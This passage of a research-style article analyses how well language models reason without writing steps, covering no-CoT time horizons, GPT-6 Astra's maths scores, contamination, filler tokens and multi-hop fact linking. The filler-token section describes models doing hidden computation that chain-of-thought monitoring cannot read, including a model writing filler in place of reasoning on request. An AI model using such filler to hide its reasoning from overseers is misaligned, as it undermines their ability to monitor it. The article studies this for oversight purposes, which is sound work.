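Human time is also a weak measure of how hard a task is to answer immediately. People do most mental work one step at a time, so the time they take doesn't show how many steps depend on each other, and a forward pass is limited by the number of dependent steps. A person might take ten minutes either to check twenty unrelated facts or to follow a chain of twenty deductions, but the chain would probably be much harder for a model that must answer at once. METR excludes tasks that split easily into independent parts, but collections built from existing benchmarks may include them.

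### Counting tokens instead of minutes

The reasoning token horizon is calculated the same way, except that it replaces human time with the number of tokens a reference reasoning model writes to solve the task. Without writing out any steps, a model with a no-CoT horizon of 1,000 reasoning tokens correctly answers half of the questions for which the reference model writes about 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

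Counting tokens avoids guesswork about human times, because a computer can count them exactly and easily for every question. It also removes the need to choose whose time to use. And because the tokens are written steps, their number is closer to what a no-CoT test takes away, which is the chance to write those steps down.

The measure depends on the reference model. A wordy model would make every horizon longer than a concise one would, so all results in a trend must use the same reference. Questions that the reference model can't solve have no reliable token count, which limits the scale at the hard end. Reasoning models may also write long checks on easy questions. Nguyen and Fithian describe a test for any such scale, whether in minutes or tokens. It estimates how hard each task is for models from their successes and failures alone, then plots that difficulty against the scale. If difficulty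 doesn't rise along the scale, a horizon on that scale means little.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double. With only two models, it is the time between their releases divided by the number of doublings. In METR's (2026) updated estimates, the horizon is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, both with reasoning allowed. That is a 61-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings. The models came out 29 months apart, in March 2023 and August 2025, so the horizon doubled about every 4.9 months.

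With more models, researchers plot the logarithm of each horizon against the release date and fit a straight line. With base-2 logarithms, the slope is the number of doublings per unit of time, and its reciprocal is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

This interval is much narrower than those of the individual horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, and the line would move up without changing its slope. An unlucky choice of hard tasks would also lower all the horizons together. But errors that grow with task length don't cancel, and estimated times are most common among METR's long tasks. An unreliable final point can also change the doubling time. The two fits for Astra differ by three doublings. In a hypothetical series that doubled ten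 times in six years, adding three doublings at the end would shorten the average doubling time from 7.2 months to 5.5.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal gain in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI models. On those tasks, raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Astra's horizon of 18.7 minutes falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, but it was measured on different tasks, for which length and difficulty may be related differently.

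Changing the tasks can alter horizons as much as changing the model. When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and revised some of the old ones, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. This increased the ratio between the two models' horizons from 16 to 59. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

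The differences between subject areas are larger still. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning tasks. Even for one company's models, the relationship between success and task length can vary greatly by setting. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic estimated that Claude's success rate on requests from software developers falls to 50% at about 3.5 hours of human work. On the Claude.ai website, success declined much more slowly with task length. People choose which tasks to bring to each service, so neither result describes Claude in general.

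Comparing models from GPT-3 to Astra on one scale requires testing them on the same tasks, which is only partly possible for the oldest models. OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3, so Kwa and colleagues tested davinci-002, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent, and plotted the result at GPT-3's release date. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on its expanded set of tasks, so its longest trend line joins old estimates for those models to new estimates for later ones.

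## How fast has mathematical ability without written reasoning grown?

In 2022, no general language model in the published comparisons could solve more than about a fifth of grade-school word problems when it had to answer immediately. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all of them. The first two rows below repeat scores from Wei and colleagues and from Sprague and colleagues, and the other two come from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*.

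| Year | Model | Test | Immediate answers correct | Wrong answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Codex | GSM8K | 19.7% | 80 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | GSM8K | 58.8% | 41 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GSM1k | 84% | 16 |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | GSM1k | 97% | 3 |

GSM1k is a set of problems that people wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K in style and difficulty, so that testers could check whether models had memorised the older set. The change of test therefore shouldn't exaggerate the improvement. If GPT-4o had memorised some GSM8K answers, its true score was below 58.8% and the rise since then was larger. The prompts differed between studies, so differences of a few points mean little. But the share of wrong answers halved between 2022 and 2024 and then fell to about a fourteenth of its 2024 level, which is far too large a drop for the prompts to explain.

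Plain arithmetic stopped being a useful measure even earlier. GPT-5.5 and Astra both scored 100% on a set of 500 arithmetic problems, while GPT-3 got about a tenth of five-digit sums right.

### From grade-school to competition problems

Competition problems are harder to answer immediately because they usually need more dependent steps and because the solver has to find the method as well as carry it out. A fairly easy example is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 999 that are multiples of 7 but not of 11. The solver has to see that the numbers to remove are the multiples of 77, count 142 multiples of 7 and 12 multiples of 77, and subtract to get 130. A model can make the two counts in parallel, but it needs both before it can subtract, and it has to do all of this before it produces the first token of the answer.

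The test of GPT-5.5 and Astra included 897 competition problems. GPT-5.5 solved 39% of them and Astra 77%. These are the results for all seven mathematics and science tests in the collection:

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 500 | 100% | 100% | none possible |
| GSM1k | 1,205 | 84% | 97% | 81% |
| Competition mathematics | 897 | 39% | 77% | 62% |
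| GPQA Diamond | 188 | 64% | 89% | 69% |
| Medical exam questions | 590 | 97% | 99% | 67% |
| A-level, multiple choice | 605 | 81% | 89% | 42% |
| A-level, written answers | 3,346 | 69% | 78% | 29% |

Astra's largest gain over GPT-5.5 in percentage points is in competition mathematics, mainly because GPT-5.5 had the most room to improve there. Astra removed at least as large a share of GPT-5.5's errors on GSM1k and on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the hardest graduate-level science questions in GPQA. The figure for the medical questions is unreliable because it is calculated from rounded scores, with errors falling from 3% to 1%.

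Astra improved less on questions from A-levels, the exams that pupils in England take at about 18. These questions are easier for people than GPQA, so difficulty doesn't explain the smaller gain. Some of the remaining errors may come from missing knowledge, ambiguous questions or the marking of written answers, which better reasoning within a forward pass wouldn't fix.

GPQA scores have risen more than the table suggests. In 2024, all 14 models that Sprague and colleagues tested scored close to chance. The correction for guessing lowers GPT-5.5's score from 64% to 52% and Astra's from 89% to 85%. Some of the improvement must come from knowledge, because a model that doesn't know the relevant chemistry can't reason its way to the answer in one pass. GPQA doesn't separate what a model knows from what it works out, so the mathematics scores are better evidence about reasoning.

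GPT-4o's 35.2% on the MATH benchmark in 2024 isn't directly comparable with the scores in the competition row, which come from a different collection of 897 problems. Nobody has published an immediate-answer score for GPT-4o on those problems or for Astra on MATH. If the results were combined, scores would appear to barely rise for two years, from 35% to GPT-5.5's 39%, and then double. The flat stretch may exist only because the 897 problems are harder than those in MATH.

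### Differences in the testing, and models from other developers

The testers set GPT-5.5's reasoning effort to "none" and drew eight answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. Astra accepts neither setting, so they ran it once per question at "low" effort with the "recall mode" prompt.

Using one sample instead of eight makes a score noisier but doesn't bias it. With 897 problems, the 95% margin of error on Astra's 77% is only about 3 points. Random sampling may have lowered GPT-5.5's score slightly, because a model can sample a wrong answer even when it gives the right one the highest probability. The new prompt is the more serious difference. The tester says the prompt helped elicit answers without a chain of thought and doubts that it harms the analysis, but did not publish GPT-5.5's scores with the same prompt.

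*Post-Reasoning* (2026) gives some idea of how much prompt wording affects scores without written reasoning, and is one of the few sources of such scores for another developer's recent model. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, on three sets of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a series of school contests. With a "Direct" prompt and no thinking mode, Haiku scored 35.1%, 27.2% and 19.6%. With a "Post-Reason" prompt, which places the reasoning after the answer, the scores rose by 2.2, 1.8 and 4.4 points. The same change raised Haiku's scores on three general reasoning tests by 1 to 8 points. If Astra is about as sensitive to wording, the prompt could account for only a small part of its 38-point lead over GPT-5.5 on competition problems.

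Haiku's scores, like others from a non-reasoning mode, are best read as upper limits, because the model could still write calculations in its replies. The scores are low enough to suggest that it wrote few. Questions in the AMC contest series have five options, so if Haiku saw the options, its lowest score is no better than guessing. This small model from late 2025 therefore seems to have had little ability to solve contest problems without written reasoning. These scores don't show how Anthropic's largest models would perform or how they would compare with Astra.

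### Two horizons from one set of answers

Astra's 50% time horizon on the 897 competition problems is 15.2 minutes if the curve is fitted once to all the questions. The median of 2,000 bootstrap fits is 24.3 minutes, with a 95% interval of 17.1 to 41.2 minutes. For comparison, AIME gives contestants three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each.

The single fit lies below the whole interval, which is unexpected because a bootstrap that only redraws questions normally gives results scattered around the original fit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* attributes such disagreements to shallow curves and recommends relying on the interval. A shallow curve explains why small changes move the horizon so much, but not why they mostly lengthen it.

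The likely cause is the part of the testers' method called a "time-uncertainty layer". Human times are uncertain, so each bootstrap round presumably changes them at random as well as redrawing the questions. Random errors in the times flatten the curve, and for a model that solves most of the problems, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer human time.

A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model solves 95% of 2-minute problems and 55% of 12-minute problems. A curve through those two points crosses 50% at 13.7 minutes. Now suppose that errors in the times put a fifth of each group in the other one. The success rates become 87% and 63%, and the curve crosses 50% at 24.1 minutes, so the model's horizon grows by three quarters even though it has solved the same problems.

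For a model that solves only a minority of the problems, the same flattening should shorten the horizon. Astra's other results match this prediction. Sixteen of the 37 benchmarks gave usable horizons. On the five where Astra scored below 50%, the bootstrap median is shorter than the single fit. On the other eleven, the median is longer for all but the Tower of London, a puzzle about moving pieces between pegs.

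This is a reason to put more weight on the 15-minute figure than the testers do. The listed times already contain errors that flattened the original curve, and the bootstrap adds more errors. METR's correction for the same problem went the other way, reducing the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. But the interval also reflects real uncertainty that the single fit leaves out, and "roughly 15 to 40 minutes" covers most of the values the data can support.

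No other mathematics test in the collection gives a usable horizon for Astra. On GSM1k, the single fit gives a horizon of 6.5 minutes, while the bootstrap median is 2.7 hours. On arithmetic, the two estimates are 1.3 hours and 12.6 hours. Astra fails so few of these questions, whether short or long, that the fitted curve is almost flat, and the testers mark both results as saturated.

### The UK government's estimate

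Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, separately estimated the 50% horizon on competition mathematics for models answering in a single forward pass. The estimates were 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published the result in Astra's system card and says it suggests that the horizon without a chain of thought may have grown by about an order of magnitude.

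AISI's figure for Astra is twice the single fit from the other test, but falls inside that test's bootstrap interval. Agreement within a factor of two is reasonable support, given how rough the estimates of human times are. The system card doesn't name AISI's problems, give their number or explain where the human times came from, so it is hard to know how independent the two results are. If both teams used the same problems or the same estimated times, they would share the same errors.

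AISI cautions that it had limited time for testing and that there is "some chance" contamination inflated the estimate. Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the model's training data.

### How many doublings?

Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is an 8.6-fold increase, or 3.1 doublings. OpenAI released both models in 2026, and Astra came out on 3 September, so the releases were at most eight months apart. That implies a doubling time of at most 2.6 months.

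Growth before that can only be estimated very roughly. If a typical GSM8K problem takes an adult about a minute, GPT-4o's horizon in May 2024 would have been slightly more than a minute, since it solved 59% of them immediately. Reaching GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes about two years later took fewer than two doublings. If the one-minute guess is wrong by a factor of two, the count changes by one doubling. Even so, three doublings between two models released in the same year would be much faster than the earlier growth.

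The accuracy scores offer a partial check. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, the odds of solving a competition problem rose from 0.64 (39 successes for every 61 failures) to 3.35, a factor of 5.2. How much this lengthens the horizon depends on how quickly success falls as problems get longer:

- If doubling a problem's length halves the odds of success (a slope of −1), the horizon grows by about 5.2 times, or 2.4 doublings.
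- If the curve is flatter, with a slope of −0.5, it grows by about 27 times, or 4.8 doublings.
- If the curve is steeper, with a slope of −1.5, it grows by about 3 times, or 1.6 doublings.

AISI's figure of 3.1 doublings falls well within this range, although AISI measured from GPT-5.6 Sol, not GPT-5.5. The check supports a large jump but isn't precise enough to distinguish two doublings from four.

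The doubling time is only indicative, because it is based on two models and a line through two points always fits perfectly. If either model is unusually good or bad at immediate mathematics for its date, the rate is wrong. AISI's published chart shows an error interval only for Astra, so the uncertainty in the starting point is unknown. The result also depends heavily on the endpoint. If Astra's horizon were 15.2 minutes, as in the other test's single fit, the same calculation would give 2.1 doublings, and the longest possible doubling time would rise from 2.6 months to 3.8. The jump from one model to its successor may also come from a single improvement in how OpenAI builds models, which would raise the level once without changing the rate at which later models improve.

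Human minutes are an especially loose measure for contest problems, because people spend much of their time trying approaches that don't work. A model that recognises the right approach immediately only has to do the final calculation, which may be short.

### Could Astra have memorised the answers?

Contamination is a more serious problem for immediate answers than for reasoned ones. Contest problems circulate online with their solutions for years, and most of the answers are single numbers. A strong model that can write out its steps can usually solve an easy contest problem anyway, so having memorised the answer adds little. When the model must answer immediately, a memorised number can let it get right a problem it would otherwise get wrong. Contamination could therefore raise no-CoT scores while barely changing scores with reasoning enabled, which would look exactly like an improvement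 in unwritten reasoning.

But memorisation would explain the whole increase from 39% to 77% only if Astra had memorised 62% of the problems that GPT-5.5 got wrong. If Astra had memorised only a random tenth of all the problems, its accuracy on the rest would still be about 74%.

Horizons are more sensitive to memorisation. If Astra had memorised a tenth of the problems, AISI's figure of 30.9 minutes would correspond to a true horizon of about 25 minutes, and if it had memorised three tenths, about 12 minutes. This again assumes that doubling a problem's length halves the odds of success, and that Astra has memorised the same share of problems at every length. Astra would need to have memorised 44% of the problems for its true horizon to be no longer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes, assuming Sol had memorised none. Contamination could therefore plausibly account for one of the three doublings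 between the two models, but hardly for all three.

Two results also provide some direct evidence against memorisation as the main explanation. Astra's score on the competition problems rises by up to 12 points when testers add filler tokens, so it wasn't simply recalling stored answers to the additional problems it solved. It also made large gains on puzzles and abstract reasoning tests outside mathematics, where memorised contest solutions wouldn't help.

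Astra scored 97% on GSM1k, which people wrote to expose memorisation, but that score doesn't rule out memorised answers. GSM1k was new to the models of early 2024. Astra was released in September 2026, and only OpenAI could check whether the questions had stayed out of its training data for the more than two years in between. Even if they had, GSM1k covers only grade-school problems. A model could solve all of those by calculation and still have memorised answers to well-known contest problems, which appear online far more often.

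The most convincing test would use a contest held after the model's training had finished, so that the model couldn't have memorized the answers to those exact questions. The two AIME papers set each year contain 30 problems in total, which gives a score of 77% a margin of error of about 15 points. That is too wide to estimate a horizon precisely, but 30 new problems should be enough to show a 38-point difference between GPT-5.5 and Astra, if it holds on problems of this kind.

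A tester could also change the numbers in old problems so that the published answers become wrong. If a model's accuracy doesn't fall, that accuracy can't have depended on stored answers. A fall would be harder to interpret, because the new numbers may make the arithmetic more difficult, as they may have done in GSM8K-Hard.

Neither approach rules out familiarity with types of problem. Contest setters reuse ideas, and a new question often needs the same trick as dozens of old ones. A model trained on thousands of problems about multiples and remainders may go straight from the question about 7 and 11 to the right subtraction. Students prepare for contests in the same way, but a high score on new contest problems then shows how well a model can apply methods it has practised. Its horizon could be much shorter on problems that need an unfamiliar method.

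## How much do filler tokens and repeated questions add?

Astra scores 77% on competition problems when it answers straight after the question, and between 89% and 90% when testers put the numbers from 1 to 500 between the question and the answer. The numbers are the same for every problem, so they give no hint about the answer. Most older models gained nothing from such filler, so the slope of a trend line depends partly on whether testers used it.

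### How text without content can help

A transformer runs all its layers at every position in the text, including those that hold only filler. Each position can draw on earlier ones, so the model can work on a question at the filler positions after it and use the results at the position that produces the answer. Filler therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel.

Unlike written reasoning, filler tokens don't increase the number of steps a model can do one after another. A written step puts its result into the text, so the model's next pass can use it from the first layer. A filler token is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it carries no result back to that layer.

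The usual way to find the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is a series of divisions, each using the remainder from the last: 252 ÷ 198 leaves 54, 198 ÷ 54 leaves 36, 54 ÷ 36 leaves 18, and 36 ÷ 18 leaves 0, so the answer is 18. Filler tokens don't shorten that series, but a model could test a different candidate divisor at each filler position, then pick the largest one that divides both numbers. This method takes much more work in total but fewer steps in a row.

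Filler before the question can't help in this way. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the computation at the filler positions can't use the question and is the same for every problem.

Repeating the question also adds positions, and it lets the model process the question again after reading all of it. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave models a list of 50 names followed by a request for the 25th. The model first processes the names before it reaches the request, but the second copy lets it process them again with the request already in its context. Repetition raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on this task from 21% to 97%.

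That task was designed to show the effect, but repetition also helped on ordinary benchmarks. In 70 tests without reasoning across seven models, it raised scores by a statistically significant amount in 47 and lowered them significantly in none. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not improve scores. For these models, tested in early 2025, the benefit seems to have come from the second reading rather than the extra token positions.

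### From no benefit to a large one

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early test of filler, which replaced a model's written reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain of thought collected for that question. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that in this and a similar experiment, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. GPT-4 gained about 10 points on GSM8K in one 2023 experiment, but showed no clear gain on three other kinds of maths problem.

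Pfau and colleagues then tested whether transformers could learn to use filler at all. They trained a small model, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of short digit strings, the model must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the strings 10, 73 and 27 qualify because each column adds up to 10. The puzzle suits filler because each filler position can add one pair of strings, and the next layer can look for a third that brings the total to zero. On lists of 12 strings, the model scored 100% with filler and 66%, close to chance, without it.

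The model learned this only with special training, in which half of the examples had the pair sums written out. Those examples demonstrated a method that splits into parallel parts. Training on filler alone gave no better accuracy than answering immediately. Training on written solutions in which each step depended on earlier ones didn't teach the model to use filler either. Most reasoning that people write down is of this kind, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

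By late 2025, some large models were benefiting from filler tokens without any known training to use them. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on four-digit multiplications and "nested arithmetic" expressions with five to seven operations, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested open models on other tasks, including chains of simple equations and sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements. The table gives some of their results as percentages of correct answers.

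| Model | Task | No filler | Filler | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nested arithmetic | 45.8 | 57.0 | +11.2 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiplication | 71.8 | 81.8 | +10.0 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Nested arithmetic | 51.0 | 61.7 | +10.7 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Nested arithmetic | 34.5 | 32.7 | −1.8 | Baherwani and colleagues |
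| DeepSeek V3.2 | Multiplication | 70.6 | 77.9 | +7.3 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| GLM-5 | Multiplication | 42.2 | 39.2 | −3.0 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Chains of equations | 31.1 | 61.0 | +29.9 | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Chains of equations | 18.4 | 36.4 | +18.0 | Brauer and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Sum of two facts | 21.1 | 24.1 | +3.0 | Brauer and colleagues |

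The largest gain that Baherwani and colleagues measured, Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic, is probably not real. When asked to produce filler, the model wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its replies. The researchers discarded those replies, and the few that remained were probably answers to easier problems. They could keep Opus 4.5 from writing out reasoning by starting its answer for it, but Opus 4.6 doesn't allow this.

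Filler also helped models link facts. In the multi-hop test described earlier, counting from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions, but only from 5% to 7% on three-hop questions. Repeating the question worked about as well as filler.

Astra's gain on competition problems grew with the amount of filler, from 2.1 points with 10 filler numbers to 6.5 with 50, 9.5 with 100 and 12.4 with 500 (95% interval 10.0 to 14.6). The 500 numbers removed more than half of Astra's remaining errors. The gain then levelled off, at 11.6 points with 1,000 numbers. On GPQA Diamond, 500 numbers added only 3.7 points, perhaps because many errors there come from missing knowledge. On a numeric strategy task with 106 questions, Astra's score fell by 14.2 points with 10 numbers.

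The change over time is less consistent than these results suggest. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that filler tokens added up to 12.4 points on MMLU and ARC, a set of science questions, for open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The smaller models tended to gain most. But in the 2024 tests by Sprague and colleagues, even a full chain of thought added only about 4 points on knowledge questions. The larger gains from filler tokens may therefore come from something other than better reasoning, such as correcting a tendency to reply in the wrong form.

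Results for DeepSeek V3 also conflict. Leviathan and colleagues found that it did not benefit from padding, yet Brauer and colleagues nearly doubled its score on equations with filler. The two studies used different tasks and prompts. Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the full stops, while Brauer and colleagues included five examples with filler in them. Some of the early failures may therefore reflect how people tested filler, as well as what the models could do.

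### Extra computation, or a different reading of the prompt?

Filler changes a prompt's content as well as its length, and any change to a prompt can alter a score. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) proposes that meaningless tokens shift the model's internal values for the meaningful ones, which helps the model use key information better. This can't be the whole explanation when the filler follows the question, because later tokens don't affect the values at earlier positions. But filler could still change how the model processes the text after it, including the cue to answer.

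Baherwani and colleagues tested several control prompts on Opus 4.5, using the word "pause" as filler. Filler placed after the question added 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on nested arithmetic. Filler placed before the question added only 1.6 points on multiplication and lowered the arithmetic score by 1.6, so an unusual prompt is not enough to produce the gain. Removing the sentence that told the model about the filler made almost no difference, so the model wasn't just responding to an instruction.

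Brauer and colleagues studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 by converting each model's internal values at each filler position into the token those values most resembled. When a question required adding two numerical facts, the first fact appeared near the start of the filler and the second further along. The total appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When a model got the sum wrong, both facts usually still appeared but the total did not.

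Those readings show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test this, the researchers copied the internal values at the filler positions from one question into the model's run on a second. The first question might be "the age at which Mozart died plus 93," and the second the same sum with a different fact. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of likely tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions therefore held question-specific results that affected the answer.

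Filler helped on chains of equations even though each equation needs the result of the one before and filler doesn't add layers. The chains were short enough for the model's existing layers to work through. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across the layers as without it, but were spread over more positions. The model may have already had enough layers but too little room at the answer position to do all the computation reliably.

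Other results support the idea that filler changes how a model treats the prompt. Dots, numbers and letters helped DeepSeek V3 about equally on sums with one fact, but scrambled sequences of similar length helped by about 10 points less. Lists of animal names cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 90.6% to almost zero because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length.

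The clearest case is a test on Qwen3-235B with no example questions in the prompt. Counting as filler raised its multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from taking in anything before them, including the question, the score was still 60.7%, so computation on the question at those positions can't explain that gain. Only the companies that make Claude, Gemini and GPT models can run this test on them, because it requires access to a model's internals.

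For Astra, comparing 10 filler numbers with 500 helps to separate the effect of extra computation from that of the changed prompt, since both prompts mention filler and differ only in how much there is. Going from 10 to 500 added about 10 points on competition problems, which looks like a benefit of extra computation. On the strategy task, the loss shrank from 14.2 points with 10 numbers to 3.8 with 500, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The 14.2-point loss probably came from the changed prompt. Extra computation therefore seems to explain most of the large gains on mathematics in the strongest models, but the prompt could easily account for gains or losses of a few points.

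The same doubt applies to repeated questions. Opus 4.5 answered 64.7% of sums of two facts correctly with a bare prompt and 84.7% when the question appeared five times. Adding ten example questions to the repeats raised this only to 85.7%. Repeats and examples may partly help in the same way, by making clear what kind of answer the tester wants.

### The effect on a trend line

Adding filler to every test favours newer models. It would leave GPT-3.5's score about the same and raise Astra's by 12 points on competition problems. On three-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro leads Opus 4 by 13 points without filler and by 27 with it.

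Filler can have an even larger effect on time horizons. It multiplies Astra's odds of solving a competition problem by about 2.5. If doubling a problem's length halves the odds of success, filler also makes Astra's time horizon about 2.5 times as long, which is 1.3 doublings. On the same assumption, the horizon grew by 2.4 doublings from GPT-5.5 to Astra without filler. A chart that used filler only for Astra would therefore show about 3.7 doublings, overstating the improvement between the models by about half.

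Testers can make the bias worse by choosing the best setting for each model. A model that benefits from filler then gets its score at the best filler length, while one that doesn't keeps roughly its score without filler. Repeating the question may distort a trend less, since it also helped older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku.

A trend line for strictly immediate answers should exclude filler for every model. A second line, with the same filler for every model, would show how much models can do with extra computation when they write nothing informative. The second line matters for oversight because models can produce filler themselves. When Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to write filler instead of reasoning, it did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, writing 25 counting tokens raised its score on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

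## How many facts can a model link before it answers?

Competition problems mainly test calculation, while multi-hop questions test whether a model can link facts it has to recall. For years, models that had to answer immediately were poor at this, even when they could state each fact separately.

### Hops and shortcuts

Each fact in such a chain is one hop. The question "What is the capital of the country where the inventor of dynamite was born?" has three hops: dynamite to Alfred Nobel, Nobel to Sweden, and Sweden to Stockholm. Nobel and Sweden are the bridges, the intermediate results that connect the hops. A model that answers immediately has to find both inside the forward pass.

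This question would make a poor test, though. Nobel and Stockholm occur together in so many texts about the Nobel prizes that a model can link them without retrieving Sweden. Nobel was also born in Stockholm, so a model that ignores half the question and gives his birthplace gets it right. Researchers call a route that skips part of the chain a shortcut. Guessing is another shortcut. If many of the answers in a test are "the United States", a model can score well by favoring that answer regardless of the rest of the question.

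### From GPT-3 to GPT-4o

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 family models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. The models often failed to combine two facts that they could state separately. The researchers defined the "compositionality gap" as the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both facts.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, including finding the birth year of a book's author and the capital of the country where a park is located. Each question came after ten examples that gave only the answers. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap shrank from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, but it didn't shrink between 70 and 405 billion. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which could write up to 2,000 reasoning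 tokens before answering, had a gap of 18%, although the two models differ in more than reasoning.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model linked the facts. When Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside a small Llama model as it gave the birth year of a film's director, they usually found no sign of the director, even when the year was right. The model seems to have gone directly from film to year. But when it had to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, the opposite showed up clearly before the translation did. The method can miss information that the model stores in an unfamiliar form, so the model may have identified the director without the method detecting it.

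The GPT-3 results are open to the same doubt. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, searched a public collection of training text for the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used. For 85% of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, which have the same weakness as the dynamite example, the figure was 100%. GPT-3 may therefore have linked facts even less often than its scores suggested.

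### Removing the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a test of 7,232 two-hop questions. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept a question only if its starting point and its answer never appeared in the same document. To catch guesses, they also gave each model the question with the specific name removed, for instance "in the year the person was born" in place of "in the year Scarlett Johansson was born". They dropped a question from a model's score if the model still answered it correctly. They counted how often each model answered the remaining questions correctly when it knew both facts.

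GPT-4o scored 7.6% without a chain of thought and 92.8% with one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 41 models, scored 8.4% without one. Scores without a chain of thought depended heavily on the type of bridge, the intermediate answer that links the facts. GPT-4o got 84.5% right when the bridge was a country and 5.7% when it was a year.

The low overall score therefore mostly reflects questions about years. Filtering removed nearly all the questions about countries, because people and places so often appear in the same document, and 96% of the remaining questions have a year as the bridge. GPT-4o would have scored about 45% on a test with equal numbers of year and country questions.

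The reason years are so much harder is unclear. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about a country appear together more often in training text, so models learn to combine them. They also examined the internal activity of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and found that it formed the bridge more often when the bridge was a country. Some of the failures on years therefore probably happen at the first hop, before the model has the year it needs for the second.

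Their best evidence that models link facts at all comes from OLMo 7B, an open model whose entire training text is public and in a known order. In 12 of the 110 cases in which OLMo knew both facts at some point, it learned the two facts first and only later began to answer the question that combines them. In those 12 cases, the starting point and the answer had never appeared together in its training text.

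### Teaching a model new facts

Testers can rule out memorised answers more firmly by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 married couples and assigned a city of birth to one partner in each couple. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, to recall these facts. For 450 of the couples, the training also included the answers to two-hop questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" They used the other 243 couples for testing.

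The models learned the individual facts and could combine them when they used a chain of thought. Without one, they scored no better than chance on the test couples, even after hundreds of examples of the same kind of question.

The order in which the model stores facts probably doesn't explain the failure. Networks seem to hold each fact in a few neighbouring layers, so a model that identifies the spouse in layer 20 can't use a birthplace stored in layer 10. But facts placed at random would be in the right order about half the time, so the model should have scored above chance rather than at chance. Llama also failed when the researchers trained it to store marriages in its lower layers and birthplaces in its higher ones.

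Llama did combine two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also combine a new fact with one it already knew. For example, the researchers taught it which real programming language a fictional person liked best, then asked when that language was first released. Across 17 sets of facts like this, the model knew over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and correctly answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions. Assuming it could answer correctly only when it knew the old fact, it succeeded in about 30% of the cases where it did. Because the people were fictional, the original training text could not have supplied the answers.

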